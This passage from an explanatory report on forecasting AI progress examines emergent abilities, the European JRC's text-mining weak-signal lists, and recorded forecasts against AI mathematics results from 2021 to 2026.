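*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a newer example of the scoring effect. Models scored near zero on a Korean reasoning test until their training had used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and then scores rose suddenly. A new ability was an unlikely cause, because the last step of one set of problems was simple division. The researchers suggested that mistakes had accumulated over the steps, as in the table above.

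The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, and that researchers still can't say which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appeared only once a model's loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes sudden changes on several such measures at once.

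Luck in training accounts for other jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. They repeated the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many model sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the groups remained distinct on a continuous measure. The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with model size.

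A laboratory normally trains only one large model at each size. If one run in ten would learn an ability, the laboratory will probably see a failure and conclude that a model of that size can't learn it. At the next size up, nine runs in ten might succeed, which would look like a jump. A rare success in a small model can therefore be an early sign, but a scanner has to look at repeated runs to find it. Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from small models and partly retrained ones, because repeatedly training a large model from scratch costs too much.

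Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement, the kind forecasters can extrapolate. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up. Scores on one common-sense test improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

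The results look better in more tightly controlled studies. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed simple power laws, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. Outside scanners rarely have that control because they compare models from different companies, which train on different and often secret data.

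### What would have caught GPT-3

In January 2020 a scanner could have written: "Within 18 months, a laboratory will train a language model ten times larger than any today. Its loss will follow the published curve, and, given a few examples, it will do some tasks that current models fail." This forecast would have come four months before GPT-3. It would have been specific about size and loss, but vague about new abilities unless the scanner also named the tasks.

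A scanner looking for early signs would have needed a fixed list of tasks that models could not yet do. Wei and colleagues later called such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". The scanner could have tested each new model on the list, using thousands of questions, asking in several ways and giving partial credit. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes by November 2019, so outsiders could have started by then without the company's help. Falling error on a task on which models still scored zero would have justified watching that task more closely.

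The method would have produced many false alarms. The list might have had 200 tasks, and the scaling laws didn't show which would jump next. The list would also have covered only abilities that someone had thought to test.

### ChatGPT as a surprise of use

Better capability tests would have helped much less with ChatGPT. By early 2022, OpenAI had trained versions of GPT-3 to follow plain instructions, using people's ratings of their answers. Such training can make a model considerably more useful without more pretraining. ChatGPT offered a descendant of those models through a free chat page. Its scores on capability tests were much the same as those of the model that developers already had.

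Even OpenAI's staff underestimated the demand. Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes a magazine report that some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached one million users in five days. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI's president later said that "none of us were that enamored by it". After two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an AI Arms Race*, Willison considers this figure more reliable than the widely repeated 100 million, which came from a web-traffic company.

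The bets look like the recorded forecasts that a look-back test needs, but the account of them appeared a year after the launch, so a strict test would require the original records. If the account is accurate, the people with the most information about the model made a large error, which suggests that they lacked a good way to think about demand.

A wild card exercise suits this problem better than a scan of research papers. In spring 2022, participants could have supposed that a million people started using a language model in a single week, and asked what must have changed. Plausible answers are that the model was free, worked in a browser and gave sensible replies without users having to write examples first. None of these required a scientific advance. The exercise would have given about eight months' warning of what to watch for, but not how likely it was, since most free demonstrations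 attract few users.

Some preparation was worthwhile even without a forecast of demand. In early 2022, a university could have tested its essay questions on GPT-3 to see which ones needed changing.

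## What European text-mining scans flagged, 2019 to 2025

Since 2019, analysts at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, have published four dated lists of weak signals of new technology. They used software to search scientific papers from every field, so they depended less on which experts they happened to consult. The lists provide the most direct test available of whether scanning picks up advances in AI. The analysts were searching during the years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and their first list came out about six months before OpenAI described GPT-3.

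### How the JRC finds weak signals

The analysts assume that when a technology starts to develop, the number of publications about it rises suddenly. They look for such rises in Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts from more than 34,000 peer-reviewed journals and from conference proceedings. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the method.

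Their software first builds a dictionary from the words, phrases and acronyms in the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million recent publications. It merges variants of the same term and ranks the terms by relevance. This produced 7,884,935 terms. The software then searches Scopus for each term, going back to 1996, to collect a separate set of documents for each.

Next comes activeness, the share of a set's documents that appeared recently. For a three-year window the formula is:

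Activeness[2019–2021] = documents from 2019–2021 / documents from 1996–2021

A topic with the same number of papers every year would score 3/26, or about 12%. The analysts calculated activeness for the latest two, three and five years and sorted the sets from highest to lowest.

The ratio does not reflect a topic's size. A topic with 36 of its 40 papers from the last three years scores 90%, while one with 5,000 of its 10,000 papers from those years scores 50%, although researchers wrote far more new papers on the second. The ratio also does not reflect how the number of papers changed within the three years. A topic with 100, 300 and 100 papers in successive years gets the same score as one with 20, 80 and 400 if both had the same number of earlier papers, even though output on the first is falling and output on the second is accelerating.

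The software then removes weak candidates. A set needs at least five documents, and the documents must resemble each other. To check this, the software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its concepts. It compares two documents, A and B, by the angle between their lists:

cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The analysts treated two documents as similar if the value was above 0.35, and counted a document as an outlier if fewer than ten others in its set were similar to it. This check removes sets whose documents share only a phrase, such as the name of a conference. Taken literally, it also makes every document in a set of ten or fewer an outlier, so the minimum set size used in practice may have been higher than five.

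People then delete spelling mistakes, rebuild each promising set with a better search that also covers patents and EU research grants, and drop "strong" signals, meaning trends already well known. This left 93 signals, about one for every 85,000 terms in the dictionary.

These last decisions leave a lot of room for judgement. Eulaerts and colleagues kept atomic-scale manufacturing despite its activeness of only 44%, because it might have a large impact. They also kept the use of patient records to judge medicines, a signal they call "actually strong", because the European Medicines Agency rated it very important.

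### How peer review and the minimum count delay a signal

Suppose researchers post one paper about a new technique online in 2017, four in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 60 in 2020, and each paper takes a year to pass peer review and enter Scopus.

| End of year | Papers online so far | Papers in Scopus so far | Three-year activeness in Scopus | What a scan of Scopus would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | None | Nothing |
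| 2018 | 5 | 1 | 100% | Too few papers |
| 2019 | 25 | 5 | 100% | Enough for a minimum of 5 |
| 2020 | 85 | 25 | 100% | Enough for a minimum of 11 |

If the analysts run the scan early each year and publish in the summer, the technique appears on a list in summer 2020, or in summer 2021 if the similarity check requires 11 papers, three or four years after the first paper. A scan of the online papers, with the same five-paper minimum, would have listed it in summer 2019.

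Activeness is 100% from the first paper in Scopus, so changing its threshold would not shorten the delay. The whole delay comes from peer review, the minimum count and the yearly schedule. A year is a rough estimate for peer review, and AI researchers often wait less because they publish mainly at conferences.

### What the four lists contained

The table names each list after the year in its title, which is not always the year of publication.

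| List | Papers up to | Scan | Published | Signals | Closest individual entry to language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | December 2018 | May to August 2019 | December 2019 | 256 | Long short-term memory networks |
| 2020 | December 2020 | Early 2021 | 2021 | 75, plus four clusters | Pointer-generator networks |
| 2021 | December 2021 | Early 2022 | 2022 | 93 | Health chatbots |
| 2024 | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | 221 | Large language models |

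The first list, in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019), has 256 entries, ten of them under neural networks. None of the entry names mentions transformers or language models. The transformer was almost two years old and GPT-2 three months old when the scan began, but the analysts used only papers from before the end of 2018.

The closest entry was long short-term memory, a design from the 1990s that reads a sequence one item at a time. It had been the usual choice for machine translation until transformers began to replace it. Eulaerts and colleagues recommended it for recognising handwriting and speech. Language researchers were abandoning it just as the scan picked it up, presumably because people in other fields were still adopting it.

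The same list contained a better clue, the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another is trained to tell them from real examples. The analysts wrote that such systems could learn to produce "images, music, speech, prose" and that they had raised concerns about fake photographs and videos. The list also included deep Q-learning, which had learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen.

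The next list, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021), drew on papers up to the end of 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. It included deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images of people) and text-to-image synthesis, in which a program draws what a sentence describes. The closest individual entry to language models was the pointer-generator network, a 2017 design for summarising documents. At each step it either copies a word from the original or supplies one of its own.

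The scan for the 2020 list had also found so many signals about blockchain, RNA, neural networks and the covid-19 virus that the analysts merged them into four clusters. A year later they again found many signals about neural networks but wrote that these "have not been considered" for the 2021 list. That list did include AI ethics, fake news detection and "green AI", which covers ways to reduce the resources that AI uses. Its entry on health chatbots covered topics such as privacy, patients' acceptance and automated diagnosis. The analysts published the list in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year.

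No list followed in 2023 or 2024. In February 2025, ERA Portal Austria's *JRC report identifies 221 emerging technologies that could shape Europe's future* (2025) announced the next one as the fourth of its kind. That list, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025), named large language models for the first time and gave them an activeness of 99.04%. It also included masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, an approach that Google's BERT had made popular in late 2018. The entry for large language models came more than two years after ChatGPT and nearly five after GPT-3, so its lead time was negative. The JRC was already using a language model, GPT-4, to write the list's descriptions.

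Even in 2025 the entry for language models was hard to pick out. According to Eulaerts and colleagues, half of the technologies in the AI group had an activeness above 90%. Six of the group's 25 entries were versions of federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A reader who did not already know about language models had no reason to think they mattered more than "vertical federated learning".

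### Why language models came so late

The lag in published sources explains the 2019 list well. The papers scanned for it ended about 18 months after the transformer appeared, when many of the follow-up papers were still in peer review. The lag explains the next two lists less well, because many papers on transformers had been published by the end of 2020.

The 99.04% figure allows a rough check. If 0.96% of the documents on large language models date from before 2021, that is at least five documents in a set of 521 or more, and at least 11 in a set of 1,146 or more. After the boom of 2023, the set very probably held more than 1,146, so the phrase had probably passed the minimum count in time for the 2020 list. But the set goes back to 1996, when researchers used the phrase for much simpler statistical models, and those older documents would have lowered the phrase's activeness.

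Ambiguous names may also have hidden the subject. In electrical engineering, a transformer is power equipment, so a search for the word would have returned decades of unrelated papers, resulting in a low activeness. "GPT" is also an abbreviation for a liver enzyme measured in blood tests, so documents containing it would have had little in common. Longer phrases avoid these problems but appear less often. This is an inference, since the JRC has not published its results for these terms.

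The analysts' decisions probably mattered most for the 2021 list. They count a strong signal as a false positive, which is reasonable for a list meant to give officials new information. Officials already knew in 2022 that neural networks existed, and a list with dozens of variants would have been tedious. However, the analysts applied this judgement to the whole field, even though a development within a famous field can be new, important and unknown to most outsiders.

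In Ansoff's terms, the neural-network signals passed the surveillance filter but not the mentality filter, because people thought they already knew the subject. Eulaerts and colleagues do not name the signals they left out, so outsiders cannot tell whether language models were among them. It seems likely, because research on language models was growing quickly.

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the signals in medicine and biotechnology, and its opinion was enough to keep a strong signal on the list. The analysts name no such reviewer for AI. If an AI researcher had reviewed the rejected signals in early 2022, the list could have included language models several months before ChatGPT was released.

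Messenger RNA vaccines may be a similar case. Doctors began giving them against covid-19 in December 2020, but the vaccines did not appear until the 2024 list. The analysts had left most signals about the virus out of the 2020 and 2021 lists, again because there were so many.

Faster detection would not have solved every problem, because the JRC sorts signals by topic and not by what a system can do. Suppose the 2019 list had included "transformer networks, activeness 95%". An official would have learned that researchers were writing about a new design, but not that larger versions might answer exam questions, write computer code or produce convincing essays. The 2024 description does list abilities, including answering medical questions and writing code for robots, but by then users had already found them.

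### What the lists got right

Text-to-image synthesis was the JRC's best early flag in AI. The analysts listed it in 2021, roughly a year before programs such as Stable Diffusion brought it to a mass public. The entry scores well for naming but poorly for specificity, since it gave no date or level of quality. Eulaerts and colleagues expected progress to come mainly from generative adversarial networks, but the popular programs of 2022 mostly used diffusion, a different technique. Officials would have been ready if they had prepared for the ability itself, but might have missed it if they had followed only adversarial networks.

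Deepfakes were less of a discovery, because the word had been in the news since late 2017 and the analysts acknowledged that the technology was not new. They listed it because it was spreading and could affect society. The listing was still useful to legislators, who had more reason to care how many people could make a fake video than when researchers first made one.

Outside AI, the 2019 list included semaglutide, a diabetes drug that later became famous as a weight-loss treatment. The method can therefore find important developments while they are still unfamiliar to the public, at least when they have a distinctive name and a steady flow of journal papers, as new drugs do. Language models in 2018 had neither a distinctive name nor a steady flow of journal papers.

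*Weak signals in Science and Technologies 2019* (Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues, 2020), the JRC's follow-up to its first list, compared Europe's papers and patents with those of other regions and named neural networks among the areas where Europe was vulnerable. This warning was correct and came before GPT-3, but it covered too many areas to help policy-makers choose neural networks as one of a few funding priorities. The analysts found vulnerabilities in 179 of the 256 signals (70%) and in 27 of 32 groups, including solar cells, viruses and 3D printing. They judged that 98 signals carried a risk of dependence on foreign technology.

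### How many false alarms the lists contain

The four lists have 645 entries in total, not counting the clusters, though some topics appear more than once. Nobody appears to have checked what became of all the entries, so there is no measured false-alarm rate. Eulaerts and colleagues warn that a list may include signals that will never lead to new technologies.

Britain's health-technology scanners, discussed in an earlier section, were correct on 14% of the technologies they expected to matter. If the JRC had the same success rate, about 90 of its 645 entries would prove important. The true share could be much higher or lower, depending on what counts as important and how many years the tester allows.

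Some entries on the lists may be false alarms. The 2019 list includes quaternion-valued neural networks, which use an unusual number system, and the 2020 list includes an "internet of musical things". The 2024 list includes non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership whose market boomed in 2021 and had collapsed by 2023. Journals were still publishing papers about the boom during the collapse, so high activeness did not mean that the subject was still growing.

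The unfiltered results were noisier. Alongside the 2020 list, the analysts printed the 106 terms they had found linked to the covid-19 virus. These included "George Floyd", "masking" and the name of a New York medical centre, which had all appeared in many papers about the pandemic. The software had correctly detected a sudden rise in the use of these terms, but a person had to work out the reason for it.

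Reading the results also takes time. At half a day per entry, an official would need 128 working days, or about six months, to read the 2019 list alone. An organisation that cares only about AI could read the ten neural-network entries in a week. A specialist could therefore manage the load, but is also the least likely to need the list. Ansoff's gradual commitment would help a general reader, who could spend ten minutes on each of the 256 entries and then half a day on each of the best 20, for a total of about three weeks.

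### Would faster sources have brought the warning forward?

Scans could instead have used preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Those scans would have picked up the best-known papers only about six months sooner. Google researchers posted the transformer paper in June 2017 and presented it at a conference that December. OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and also presented it that December.

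Scanning preprints would have mattered more for work that never went through peer review. OpenAI released the GPT-2 paper on its own website, and its scaling-law paper and Baidu's earlier one appear to have circulated only as preprints. These three papers were among the most informative signs of what was coming, but a database of peer-reviewed publications would not have included them. A scan of preprints would also have needed to cover company websites to find the GPT-2 paper.

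A scan of preprints up to the end of 2019 would probably have flagged BERT and similar models, because researchers wrote many papers about them that year. An entry in early 2020 would have come a few months before GPT-3 and more than two years before ChatGPT. Running the JRC's method on preprints from those years would test this inference. The test should also count false alarms, since a faster and less selective source would produce more of them.

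The JRC already had a measure that favoured fast-moving research. For the 2019 list, Eulaerts and colleagues calculated the "hotness" of each signal:

Hotness = (1 + share of conference papers) × (number of different journals / number of publications)

Suppose a topic has 100 publications in 40 different journals and proceedings. If 70 of the publications are conference papers, its hotness is 1.7 × 0.4, or 0.68, compared with 0.40 if none are. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so a ranking that used hotness might have moved their topics up, but the analysts used hotness mainly to plot signals that were already on the list.

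Patents would have helped less. Eulaerts and colleagues found few of them among the AI signals and suggested this was because researchers share code openly, algorithms are hard to patent, and the field moves too fast for patent offices. Companies often keep their methods secret instead.

It is also hard to tell from publications who is ahead, because some language-model research is kept secret or released outside journals. The 2024 list compares each country's share of papers on a technology with its share of papers in all fields. By this measure, using data that ended in 2023, China was under-specialised in large language models. By the time the list came out, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had released some of the strongest language models that anyone could download.

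Software and computing data could have filled part of the gap. Google released BERT's code soon after the paper, and other programmers quickly built on it, so a count of new software projects would probably have risen within months. The rapid growth in model size before GPT-3 was even easier to follow, because someone could have plotted it from a few public announcements without analysing any text. But they would have had to decide in advance that language models were worth following, whereas the JRC's software was meant to find topics that nobody had chosen.

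With the 2020 list, the analysts published the covid-19 terms they had set aside. Without any new data, they could also have published the neural-network signals they left out of the 2021 list, ranked by recent growth. An AI researcher could have read those in an afternoon and told the Commission which ones deserved a closer look.

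## Mathematics, 2021 to 2026: recorded forecasts against results

The JRC's lists gave no dates or probabilities, so a tester can show that an entry came late but not how likely anyone thought the event was. Forecasters have recorded dates and probabilities for AI progress in mathematics since 2021, and the results are hard to dispute because most test problems have one right answer. This makes it possible to compare weak signals, probability forecasts and trend extrapolation on the same events.

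### The MATH contest of 2021

MATH is a benchmark, or standard test, of problems from contests for strong American high-school students. When researchers introduced it in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, while computer science students solved 40% to 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, the test's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and thought substantial progress would require new algorithms.

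In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, which pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and MATH.

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
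|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They did not expect about 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. Progress was slower than they forecast on a third test, which measured how well programs resist images altered to fool them.

A single deadline is a poor test of forecasters when progress comes in jumps, and the size of the error on MATH depended on one publication date. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If it had waited until July, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

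Trend extrapolation would have done no better, since the curve was almost flat. The history of other tests was a more useful guide. Scores on LAMBADA, the test of predicting missing last words, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

A scanner could have seen the methods behind Minerva. Google trained its largest language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. If 35 of 100 attempts give the correct answer, 18, and no other answer appears more than ten times, this method picks 18 even though most attempts are wrong. With one attempt per problem, Minerva scored about 34%.

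Researchers had published the main ingredients by April 2022, so someone who combined them would have had almost three months' warning. But most of those papers came out after the forecasts closed in September 2021. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had even reported that models were less accurate when asked to write out the steps first.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

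Steinhardt made his own forecast on 17 July 2022. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes how his research group spent one meeting listing considerations. He then estimated how much each likely improvement would add to the MATH score, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points.

In June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that these scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Most of the improvements on his list had happened, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

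The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of about 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did about as well as he did. Two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but his method took little effort and he published his reasons beforehand.

### The tournament of 2022

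The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts). The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

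The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
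|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. These odds exaggerate the error, because the same improvements in language models drove all four results, so people who were wrong about one were likely to be wrong about the rest.

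The superforecasters erred partly because they missed a recent result. In the first round, typically in July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better partly because they knew of this result in time. In Ansoff's terms, the superforecasters' oversight was a failure of surveillance, which an up-to-date table of scores would have fixed.

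Both groups also underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Expecting such low spending would naturally lead a forecaster to expect slower progress.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, but for olympiad gold there were hardly any earlier AI scores to extend.

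The gold-level result came in July 2025, when a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). It was a surprise by the standard of 2022 but much less of one by July 2025. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier. Just before the 2025 contest, forecasters on Metaculus (*In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize*, 2023) expected a language model to win gold in January 2026. Their question required a publicly available model, and DeepMind had not yet released its winning one.

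Surveys of AI researchers had a similar weakness. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language abilities came sooner than expected, and games and robotics came later. In mid-2022, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could write one a few months later.

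### The signs before reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and its training rewards reasoning that leads to correct results. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the whole solution is right only 36% of the time. A model that corrects half its mistakes raises this to 60%.

| Date | Sign | Who could easily see it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google researchers show that worked examples lead large models to solve problems step by step | Machine-learning researchers |
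| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which a second model checks each step | Machine-learning researchers |
| July 2023 | Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search before acting, joins OpenAI to make such methods general | People who followed him online |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on an OpenAI project called Q* | Newspaper readers |
| July 2024 | Reuters links Q* to a reasoning project called Strawberry | Newspaper readers |

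On 22 November 2023, during the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. Some at the company reportedly thought a system called Q* might be a breakthrough. Given vast computing resources, it could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon reported that the board had never received one.

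Taken literally, the story described little that was new, since GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a test of grade-school word problems that March. The story gave no method, score or date, so readers guessed at the details from the name.

It was still a usable weak signal, because it named the right company and the right ability. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, almost ten months later. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on a hard qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad team, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In December it announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, from 2% to about 24%. Forecasters had no trend to extend on FrontierMath because the test was only six weeks old.

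Suppose a scanner in November 2023 saw a 20% chance of a large jump in mathematical ability within 18 months, and thought such a rumour twice as likely if the jump was coming as if it was not. The rumour should then have raised the forecast to 33%, because the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2. That would justify a few days' work but no expensive preparation.

The May paper, from the same company, would have been the best place to start. It set the 69.6% record on MATH that Steinhardt had been forecasting. Checking each step added about ten more points, although that higher score didn't meet the forecasting contest's rules on training data. From the paper, a scanner could have replaced the vague rumour with a testable forecast: "By the end of 2024, OpenAI will release a model that spends longer on hard problems and solves far more of them."

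### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had more scores to work with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted the best scores for the end of 2025. The last column below shows the gain they expected divided by the actual gain, both measured from the best scores after o3's announcement.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
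|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |

The forecasts for mathematics and research tasks were almost exact. The main failure was the forecast for Cybench, a hacking test. Judging by the reasons that a few dozen participants gave, some had thought the test was hard but had not extrapolated from its earlier scores. Others were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, and wrongly expected them to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

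Participants also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so the claim that they always underestimate AI is too strong. The participants overestimated progress on SWE-Bench, and the 2021 forecasters overestimated progress on altered images. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent public predictions and found four too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Those five are a poor sample because they were chosen for their prominence.

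The worst underestimates came when a new method arrived between the forecast and the result, as with Minerva and the olympiad. The survey's participants made their forecasts just after o3 appeared, so they only had to judge how far a known method would go in a year. Half of them also expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were unusually enthusiastic about AI, so a sample of ordinary researchers might have forecast less progress.

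### What AI systems proved in 2026

In 2026 the results moved from tests to open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the olympiad, and Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that people could verify the counterexample very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

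On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

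In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, in 372 papers by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Independent Lean experts endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

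### How far ahead people had placed these results

| Date of forecast | Who forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 people on Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem independently: median December 2033 |
| August to September 2025 | 277 experts | AI solves or substantially helps solve one: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | 61 people on Metaculus | Anyone solves the next one: median September 2031 |
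| November 2025 | 21 people on Metaculus | Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis: December 2059 |
| June 2026 | 17 people on Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem independently: median December 2035 |

The 277 experts belonged to a panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) report, a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

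The experts' written reasons show how they treated one signal. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might finish within a year and a half. Journalists later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Experts with high forecasts often cited his statement as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed such corporate announcements. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from "being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

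If the journalists were right about which problem Hassabis meant, a rival company's solution came only about two months after the end of his range. Distrust was still reasonable, because in October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems when it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

The panel's question required recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. In an interview for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland said he had therefore gone down to 2% for 2027, while giving 40% for 2030. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the experts' 10% for 2027 was too high under the rules, even though the capability arrived earlier than most of them expected. Testing the forecasts only against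 how the question resolved would miss that early arrival.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved in the wrong direction, lowering the chance of success before 2030 from 39% in January 2025 to 26.5% by June 2026. This may mean little, because there were few participants and the question required a peer-reviewed paper. On a simpler question, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people had put the chance at 58%.

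The Riemann hypothesis was a clearer surprise. Metaculus's median forecasts put its proof 33 years too late, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters on the expert panel had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone is little evidence that their forecast was poor.

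Some people changed their minds before these proofs arrived. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal by 2030, which implies he put the chance at 25% or less. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI had announced ten new results, although no journal had yet accepted such a paper. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way. Instead, their superhuman strengths made up for the human skills they lacked. His expectation is an example of the mentality filter affecting someone who followed the subject closely.

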